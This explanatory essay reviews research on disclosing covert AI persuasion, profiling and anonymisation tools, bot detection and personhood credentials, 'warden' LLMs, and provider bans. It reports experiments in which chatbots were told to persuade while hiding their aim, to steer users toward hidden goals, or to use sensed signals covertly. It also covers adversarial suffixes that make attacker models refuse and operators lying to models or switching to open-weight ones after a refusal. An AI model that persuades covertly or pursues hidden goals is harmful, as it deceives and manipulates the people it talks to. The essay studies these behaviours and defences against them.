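Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's disclosure rule for chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers told the model to argue for a policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They chose issues on which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found fairly large persuasive effects, so that a disclosure would have an effect to reduce.

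Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which notice they had seen. A control group of 509 people saw no notice. Another 494 saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The other 497 saw the same card with an extra box, which said that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had instructions not to admit this. Below the box was an excerpt from the chatbot's instructions.

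Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions. Adding the aim and instructions to the label cut the effect by an estimated 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), after adjusting for people's starting opinions.

A difference that is not statistically significant can mean that a label does nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. An equivalence test helps to separate these possibilities. Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided to treat the label's effect as practically zero if the data ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The adjusted difference between the label and no label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval lies within the limits, so the effect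 counted as practically zero. The label could still have changed the chatbot's effect by 2 points, about a sixth of the total.

This null result may not apply to covert AI. In every group, including among people who had seen no label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group falsely remembered seeing a label. Only about ten people in that group thought they had talked to a human or were unsure, which is too few to analyse. The experiment therefore shows that an AI label does very little for people who already know they are talking to an AI, but it cannot show whether a label would help people who think they are talking to a human.

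The experiments that introduced the same LLM to some people as a human and to others as an AI are closer to the situation of the woman on the forum. Their results range from no detectable difference to a difference of about 6 points. Disclosing Dave's aim might also affect her more than it affected these participants, who had at least heard that a campaign was involved, but nobody has tested this.

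The intent disclosure also combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to keep quiet about the aim. That instruction may explain much of the drop in influence, because it makes the chatbot look dishonest. An open campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so a plain notice that a chatbot opposes the bus tax might reduce its influence by less than half.

### Why knowing the aim might help

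The usual explanation is persuasion knowledge, a theory that *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) set out for advertising and sales. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they use this knowledge to decide how to respond. For example, people interpret a friendly recommendation differently once they learn that the speaker earns a commission.

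An AI label tells people who is speaking, but it may not make them think about whether the speaker is trying to persuade them. Research on sponsored content, such as brands in films and paid blog posts, makes a similar distinction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets and separated recognising that something is advertising from understanding that it is meant to persuade. Recognising the advertising helped people remember the brand, but only understanding the intent changed their opinion of it.

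Overall, disclosures made people more resistant and lowered their opinion of the brand, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to buy it or otherwise support it. The theory also predicts less than its popularity suggests. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a later meta-analysis, finds that in most studies persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively and judge marketers less favourably, but the findings vary considerably.

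Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's measurements mostly fit the theory. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who had seen the chatbot's aim were more aware that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale) and argued back more in their heads (by 0.49 points, also on a seven-point scale). These participants also found the chatbot more manipulative and felt colder towards it, but were not significantly angrier. The AI label alone did not significantly raise either awareness or arguing back.

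These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers collected them after asking about the policy. People who kept their opinion may conclude that they had argued back. People who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion will also naturally agree that it tried to. The chat transcripts are a better test, because people wrote their messages before giving their final opinion. Of those who knew the aim, 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. The difference supports the theory, but most people never used such a phrase, so we can't tell from it how much of the 6.8 points came from arguing back.

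People who knew the aim sent slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not rush to leave, though everyone had to complete two rounds. On a real forum, some people would stop reading when they saw the notice, so disclosure could reduce an operator's total influence by more than half.

This reduction may not always be desirable. An automated fact-check rated about 96% of the chatbot's 12,681 checkable claims as accurate, so the disclosure mostly weakened arguments built on true statements. Knowing a chatbot's aim can still help people allow for what it leaves out, but the same disclosure might make them discount accurate information from a health service's chatbot.

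### Shoppers who chose the sponsored book anyway

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a much less encouraging result for disclosing an aim. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a large catalogue. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When an LLM had secret instructions to promote those books, 61.2% of people chose one. When the researchers warned people that the LLM would promote some products and labelled each one "Sponsored", 55.5% still did.

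The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1 point. Without any influence, about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book, so the LLM had added about 41 points. Halving that influence would require a drop of more than 20 points, which is outside that interval. The two groups took part in separate rounds about two weeks apart, but that is unlikely to hide a drop that large.

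One possible reason is that the labels marked the sponsored books, while the LLM's success was more closely linked to how it treated the others. It praised the sponsored books and described the others briefly or with added caveats. A reader could not tell from a "Sponsored" label that the book next to it had been given an unfairly dull description. Even with the warning and the labels, people scored only 35% on average at identifying the promoted books. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice was more specific, because it stated which position the chatbot would defend and how.

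The two experiments also involved different kinds of decisions. Someone with an opinion on a tax has a view to defend, whereas someone choosing between unfamiliar novels may not mind that one is sponsored if it sounds enjoyable. Neither experiment varied both the type of decision and the wording of the notice, so it is unclear which matters more.

### Warnings about tailored advertisements

Profiling disclosure has a weaker record. Carrella and colleagues tested it on people in Britain who had scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten of the advertisements matched the person's openness and five did not. Five of the matching ones, chosen at random, came with a pop-up warning that the person had to close.

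In the first study, the pop-up also explained microtargeting and its dangers. In the second, the researchers moved the explanation to the instructions, checked that people understood it, and shortened the warning. It now said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". The third study repeated the second with people who had not taken part in the team's earlier research.

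| Study | People | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The figures are average persuasiveness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the third study, and barely (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues also ran equivalence tests and concluded that the warning made no practical difference in any of the studies.

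That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers treated any effect below 0.126 points as negligible, but the advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still been counted as having a negligible effect. Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a reduction in ratings of about 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage. The uncertainty range runs from almost none of the advantage to nearly half. The warnings may have helped slightly, but they left most of the advantage in place.

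Carrella and colleagues suggest that people may have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. *Too see, or not to see?*, a dissertation on labels for targeted political advertisements, provides some support for this. In one of its four studies, a prominent label on Instagram made people more likely to recognise the targeting. Recognising the targeting led them to see more benefits in it and did not raise their privacy concerns.

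Part of the advantage may also have come from the advertisements' political content, as in Simchon and colleagues' tests of real advertisements. A warning about an advertisement's style doesn't give people a reason to dislike a policy they already support.

The source of the data probably matters too. Carrella and colleagues told participants that the personality scores came from questionnaires they had filled in on the same survey site, whereas the woman on the forum never answered a questionnaire for Dave. Earlier research, cited by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in the study described below, found that advertisements became less effective when people learned that the advertiser had inferred facts about them or collected data elsewhere. A notice that an AI had read the woman's old posts and guessed that she was worried about her mother might therefore put her off far more than a pop-up about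 style.

### Spotting a tailored message is not resisting it

People can learn to recognise tailoring for themselves. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed young British women ten beauty advertisements, five written for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which were aimed at people like them. Beforehand, half of the 284 women in the first experiment answered eight questions about their extraversion and saw how they compared with other people. The rest did the same for an unrelated trait, their interest in technology. The women who had reflected on their extraversion were right 90% of the time, and the others 64%.

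A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the exercise helped. Women who answered the questions without getting a result were 83% accurate. Those who read a description of extraversion were 72% accurate, hardly better than the 70% among those who read about the unrelated trait. So people had to think about where they themselves stood on the trait advertisers were targeting, not just be told which trait it was.

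The researchers did not measure whether the women who spotted the tailoring liked the products any less. A woman who correctly identifies "Love the spotlight" as a slogan for extraverts may like it for that reason. Carrella and colleagues' pop-up in effect detected the tailoring for people, and the tailored messages kept most of their advantage. In the dissertation on political advertisements, people who were aware of the targeting resisted the message more, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

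The task was also easier than recognising what Dave is doing, because the women knew that every advertisement targeted a personality type and could compare ten of them. The woman on the forum sees only the version of Dave that the system produced for her.

### When the data come from a heartbeat

A system can also tailor its messages to signals that people do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers revealed the sensing halfway through.

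While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the signals. Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. They moved at least one point towards it in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

This does not show that the model could read emotions. In the conversations with sensing, the chatbot had extra instructions as well as extra data, and it asked fewer questions and made more statements. That more assertive style could have had the same effect without a sensor. Giving the model another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would be a good test.

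After the researchers revealed the sensing, persuasiveness ratings fell sharply and the advantage of sensing shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.33 points, but opinions moved about as much as before. The announcement always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or the change of topics could also explain the lower ratings. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a real change in how far opinions moved. Still, the results show why persuasiveness ratings, which Carrella and colleagues relied on, are an uncertain guide to influence. One participant knew about the sensing but could not tell how the chatbot was using it.

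### What a useful notice would have to contain

A full disclosure for the Dave account might read: "This account is an AI. A group opposing the bus tax pays for it, and its instructions are to persuade you to vote no. It has read your posts since 2019 and guessed that you worry about the cost of care." Of these statements, the one about the instructions has the best evidence of reducing persuasion. There is less evidence that disclosing the profile does so, but the woman reading it could correct a wrong guess or object to the use of her posts. No experiment has tested such a notice on people who believed they were talking to a human.

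It is unclear when a disclosure works best. In experiments on product placement, Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (*Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?*, 2013) found that a disclosure beforehand left people's attitudes to the brand as favourable as no disclosure did, while a disclosure afterwards corrected them. Eisend and colleagues describe the earlier findings on timing as contradictory, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice worked although people saw it before and during the chat. In a conversation about a vote, people may leave before they see a notice at the end. A disclosure also has to be hard to miss. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people on advertising inside chatbot replies, 49% noticed no advertisements even with a disclosure. Very few clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about the advertising, so a truthful answer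 in the conversation may reach people who ignore a label.

Repetition could weaken any of these notices. Most of the experiments showed people a disclosure in a single session, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to it. But Eisend and colleagues point out that experience could also make people better at dealing with persuasion. A notice that names a particular aim may hold attention longer than an identical "AI-generated" badge on every chatbot, but establishing this would require an experiment lasting weeks or months.

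Operators also have good reasons to lie about a chatbot's aim. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the campaign had half the effect on people who knew the chatbot's aim, and they found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. By Chen and colleagues' cost estimates for a political chatbot, halving its effect would raise the cost of a vote from $74 to about $147. Dave's operator might therefore describe him as an assistant that "helps residents discuss local transport", which is vague enough to be hard to disprove.

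Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could start by comparing the notice with the LLM's instructions, which the model's supplier may hold. But an operator could train a model to oppose the tax and then give it neutral instructions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore suggest independent audits of the model's behaviour as well as its instructions. Auditors could ask Dave about the tax many times, from both sides, and see whether he always argued against it. To check what information Dave had about each person, they would need something like the log that Wei and colleagues propose, which would record the personal signals the model received, when it received them and its instructions for using them. These checks would not reveal who was paying for Dave, so an investigator would also need the consultancy's contracts and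 bank records.

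## What protects people when the operator does not disclose?

Auditors can check a chatbot only after someone has found it. If the consultancy behind Dave ignores every disclosure rule, the woman on the forum depends on defences that work without its cooperation. The earliest defences limit what the consultancy can learn about her before Dave's first reply.

### Hiding old posts

Since June 2025, Reddit has let users hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile pages, so strangers can't read their full history there. But the posts stay visible in their original threads, and other people may already have copies. For a study of what Reddit users read, Simchon and colleagues collected 3.5 million comments by 25,000 users, partly from a free archive of Reddit activity.

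Reddit may also make it harder to read the site anonymously. Hutchinson's *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (2026) reports that the company wants people to log in to use the site. A login requirement would make bulk copying easier to notice, but Dave already has an account. Reddit also earns money by licensing posts to Google, for a reported $60 million a year according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

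Limits on data sales mainly protect records that were never public. California's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to tell all registered data brokers to delete their data, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. But California's privacy law does not protect information that people have made public themselves, so it would probably not cover the woman's forum posts.

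### Removing the clues from a text

People who want to keep posting in public can try to remove the clues to their traits. Ordinary anonymisation software looks for names, addresses and places, and misses clues that depend on context. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona.

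Their method uses two LLMs. One, the attacker, guesses the writer's traits and explains which words revealed them. The other rewrites those words, and the attacker tries again, for up to five rounds. In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the traits from the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the obvious details. After five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4, it still correctly inferred 41.6%.

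Some of the remaining correct guesses come from stereotypes. If a comment discusses shades of lipstick, an LLM will guess that the writer is a woman even after the rewriting has removed every mention of her sex. Precise facts are easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could name the right city for 1.3% of the writers whose city had been inferable, but the right country for 46.1%. Hiding her city wouldn't help the woman much, because she posts on a local forum.

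Fifty people also rated rewritten versions of invented comments. For 93% of the LLM's versions, most raters considered the text a usable replacement in an online conversation, compared with 37% for the Microsoft tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the LLM's versions scored 0.79 for preserving meaning after one round and 0.67 after three. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

Using a commercial LLM to rewrite private text to hide personal traits means sending that text to another company. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) avoids this by training a small Llama model to rewrite text on the user's own computer. During training, the model earned a higher score when an attacker could make fewer confident guesses from its version, as long as the text stayed readable and close to the original. The researchers tested it on invented comments, the harder of which reveal traits only through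 context. A stronger LLM acted as the attacker and also judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

| Version of the comments | Traits inferred, main set | Meaning kept, main set | Traits inferred, harder set | Meaning kept, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's tool | 61% | 0.94 | 73% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.68 |
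| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 | 33% | 0.36 |

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh describe GRASP's trade-off between privacy and usefulness as comparable to or better than that of leading commercial models. However, their measure of usefulness averages preservation of meaning with readability and the absence of invented content, so a fluent comment can still score well when it no longer makes the writer's point. Judged by meaning alone, GRASP sacrifices a lot of usefulness for its extra privacy. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) also warns that small local models can ruin a text's usefulness with this kind of repeated rewriting.

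GRASP did little to hide income. On the main set, the attacker guessed income correctly 56% of the time before rewriting and 61% after rewriting with GRASP's best-balanced version. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewriting is a weak defence for traits with only a few possible values, such as sex or income level, because the attacker can still guess.

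The researchers therefore try to make the attacker's LLM refuse. Their software adds a short string to the end of a post, then repeatedly changes parts of it at random, keeping the changes that make an LLM more likely to begin its answer with something like "I cannot". Together with rewriting, this cut the accuracy of inferences by open-source models from about 50% to below 5%. The search needs access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers could use only rewriting against closed commercial models. The strings also work to some extent on other models, but an operator who noticed the refusals could remove the strings by deleting the last line of every post.

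All these tools have to be used before a post goes online, and sometimes the revealing detail is the reason for posting. The woman asked what a care home costs because she needed to know. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about online communities in general, where the details that identify people also make the discussion worth reading. Since tailoring adds little to an LLM's influence, rewriting posts is probably more useful for hiding one's name and private life from strangers than for protecting one's opinions from Dave's influence.

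### Finding machine-run accounts

Readers can't reliably recognise a disguised LLM, and one instructed to hide what it is will rarely disclose that it is an LLM. Finding covert accounts is therefore mainly a job for the platform, whose software can use evidence that readers don't see, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet connection.

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Its updated AI systems also stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). These figures omit the covert accounts that remain and the people Reddit removed by mistake, so they are not error rates. The University of Zurich's experiment provides rare evidence of how many covert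 accounts Reddit catches, since Reddit caught 62% of the experiment's accounts within two weeks.

Mistaking people for bots is also hard to avoid, because some people behave like bots. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) describes how Reddit users also post repetitively by hand. Software that judges the writing itself can be worse. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but a forum comment gives them much less text than an essay.

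Even a small rate of false accusations matters when covert accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are covert AIs. Its detector catches 62% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the human accounts. It then flags

0.62 × 1,000 = 620 machines and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 people.

About 94% of the flagged accounts belong to people, so a platform that bans every flagged account would remove about 16 people for each machine. For even half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,600. Platforms could reduce the harm from wrongful bans by letting flagged users show that they are human.

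### What a human check proves

Since the Zurich experiment, Reddit has moved toward labeling bots and checking that suspicious accounts are human. In 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company would need to know "whether you are a human" but never wanted to know users' names, according to Administrata's *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) dates the detailed policy to 25 March 2026. Permitted automated accounts now carry an "[App]" label, and accounts that behave suspiciously may have to pass a human check or face restrictions. In November 2026, Novaknown reported that Reddit still asked for proof only when it suspected a bot.

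The main check uses a passkey, a secret key stored on a phone, computer or security stick. The website sends the device a random number, the owner unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the key. This shows that someone unlocked the device, but not who they are or whether they have done the same for 50 other accounts. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit says that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality" and show only that "a human probably did something".

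If 5% of the 9,990 flagged people in the example cannot or will not complete this check, the platform restricts about 500 of them. The consultancy can have an employee unlock a phone whenever Reddit asks, which takes less than a minute. In the worst case, all 620 machines pass and the check restricts only people. The check should work better against low-effort spam, whose operators may not bother to respond.

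A personhood credential would also show that the account's owner is a different person from the owner of every other account. In 2008 the computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed an early version of this idea, "pseudonym parties", where everyone turns up at the same time to collect one anonymous token, so nobody can collect two. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues adapted the idea to the problem of AI accounts in *Personhood credentials* (2024). Under their proposal, an issuer such as a government or a company checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have its credential. The person can then use the credential on many websites without naming themselves.

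Suppose the woman's phone creates a secret number s. The issuer checks her in person and adds a scrambled version of s to its list of members, without learning s itself. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a pseudonym,

N = H(s, forum),

where H is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the forum that N comes from the secret of someone on the list, without revealing s or which member she is.

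If she tries to open a second account, her phone must produce the same N, so the forum can refuse it. On another website the formula gives a different N, so the two sites can't tell that they share a user. Even if the issuer and the forum compare records, they can't use the credential to link her name to her account.

The best-known working system is World ID, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped found. It scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit was considering World ID as an alternative to passkeys. Altman has an interest in both World ID and OpenAI, whose products make it harder to tell who is human online.

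None of these checks shows who wrote a post. A credential belongs to the account holder, who can pass the check and then let an LLM write everything. Reddit accepts this for now. Huffman says that using AI to write is part of how people will communicate, and that the company aims to make sure a "real, live human" is behind each account. Matt Robb, the seller whose AI agent sent a buyer to his empty house, would have passed any of these checks.

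A credential can limit the number of accounts per person. A consultancy with six employees could run six accounts on the forum, and would have to rent or steal other people's credentials to run more. The dating-app studio with 4,700 AI personas would have needed thousands of people willing to lend their credentials. But Dave needs only one account to answer everyone who writes about the bus tax, so a limit of one account per person would mainly stop him from inventing neighbours who agree with him.

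### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

Reddit users have reason to worry about any identity check. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) points out that people use the site to confess secrets, ask for sensitive advice and expose wrongdoing. Some would stay silent if they feared that a check could identify them, even if the fear was unfounded.

Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes Huffman as replying that no system Reddit uses will reveal people's real identities to Reddit, or their usernames to anyone else. Outside experts can check much of that promise if Reddit uses a well-built zero-knowledge system, but if it uses an ID service, users have to trust the companies involved. Reddit calls government ID services its least private and least preferred option, but says that countries including Britain and Australia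 require it to use them.

A credential also can't protect people whose own posts identify them. For people with long posting histories, an LLM agent that can work out their names may threaten their anonymity more than a carefully designed check that they are human.

Biometric checks raise a different privacy problem, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Spain's data protection authority temporarily stopped World's iris scans in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Supporters reply that an issuer needs to keep only a code for spotting repeat applicants and can store it separately from records of what people do online. Their reply addresses concerns about tracking better than concerns about leaks.

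Any requirement will also exclude some people, such as those without a recent phone, identity papers or a nearby place to enrol. Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers and different ways to qualify. That would exclude fewer people, but someone with credentials from five issuers can open five accounts on a site that accepts them all. Criminals could also take credentials from people who have little choice, such as the trafficked workers whom the scam compounds already hold by force and could make enrol.

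Reddit checks only suspicious accounts, which spares most users these burdens, but it never checks an account whose posts and behaviour look like an ordinary neighbour's. For a local forum, requiring a credential only for replies about an upcoming vote might be a reasonable middle course, though nobody seems to have tested it.

### A second AI on the user's side

If Dave gets past the platform's checks, the woman could still get help during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second LLM that reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns the user. The warden can't block or change the other AI's messages, and the user decides what to do.

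The researchers recruited 120 people, and about half of them had a warden. Each person made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which folders to let a coding assistant open, which plan to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. In the other two it was honest. The AI was Gemini 3 Flash in all four decisions, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

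People made the choice that matched the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some would have made the same choice with honest help, so the AI did not cause all of these decisions. The warden reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for the board plan and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result was not statistically significant. With about 120 hidden-goal conversations in each group, the true average reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 47 points.

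The warden also warned people about honest assistants, and their rate of good decisions with those assistants fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses for steering. Whether the warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how common hidden goals are. Let q be the share of conversations in which the AI has one. If every bad decision costs the same, the benefits and harms balance when

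35.0 × q = 8.6 × (1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 0.20. In the experiment q was 0.5. If fewer than one in five AI helpers had a hidden goal, the warden would spoil more decisions than it saved. But losing one's savings is worse than being too careful with an honest broker. If a successful manipulation costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the warden is worth having once q exceeds about 2.4%. Some of the false alarms were also mild. People who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the files it needed.

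The researchers ran another 16,212 conversations in which an LLM also played the user. The AI with a hidden goal succeeded in 34.7% of these without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. In a smaller comparison, full warnings with reasons worked much better than a fixed notice of risk. The simulations cost about four cents per conversation for all the models combined, so price is not the main obstacle. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help people.

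Nobody has tested a warden against an AI that people mistake for a human. Participants in this study knew they were dealing with an AI. Most of their decisions also had a better answer that the warden could work out from the task, which a bus tax does not. The warden could object if Dave used guilt or false urgency, or suggest checking his figures, but it could not detect from the chat that his father doesn't exist. If Dave made only the true argument about $200 a year, the warden would have no reason to interrupt.

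A warden may also have difficulty catching slow deception, as did the commercial filters that missed every invented romance scam. It is told to stay silent unless it sees clear signs of manipulation, so it might miss weeks of courtship, but it could still help when the scammer asked for money. The user, or the company that makes their phone or messaging app, would have to install the warden and let it read private conversations. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running it on the user's own device to protect privacy, and warn that its biases could affect people's decisions.

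### What AI companies can stop

When an operator uses a commercial LLM, the provider can read the operator's instructions to it. The large providers forbid fraud and covert influence campaigns, search for violations, and ban the accounts they find. These searches can reveal an operation that looks harmless to each person it contacts. If an LLM poses as a woman's friendly neighbour, she sees only her own conversation, but the provider may have a record of the instruction to pose as a neighbour and of hundreds of similar conversations.

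Profiling is harder to police than impersonation. Yan and colleagues note that requests to infer someone's traits look harmless, and LLMs usually do not refuse them. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about stopping the identification of pseudonymous users, because their system splits the job into summarising, searching and ranking, which people ask LLMs to do every day for good reasons. Operators can also lie about their purpose, as the Zurich researchers did when they told their LLM that the Reddit users had consented. Closer monitoring would catch more of this, but it would also mean examining more private conversations and questioning more novelists and legitimate researchers.

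A ban also can't stop an operator who has downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. The operator can run the model on private machines, where no provider can see the instructions or cut off access. The Chinese law-enforcement user who asked ChatGPT for a campaign plan, and was refused, described using models this way. One of the LLMs in the Zurich experiment was open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could have run it without a provider.

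Profiling needs even less computing power. GRASP's rewriting model is small enough to run on a user's own machine, and it guesses traits when checking its work. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge that someone could misuse it to profile people, though more capable models are already available. A provider's ban would slow Dave's operator down somewhat and perhaps lower the quality of the output, but the forum would then be the only company with a record of what he wrote.
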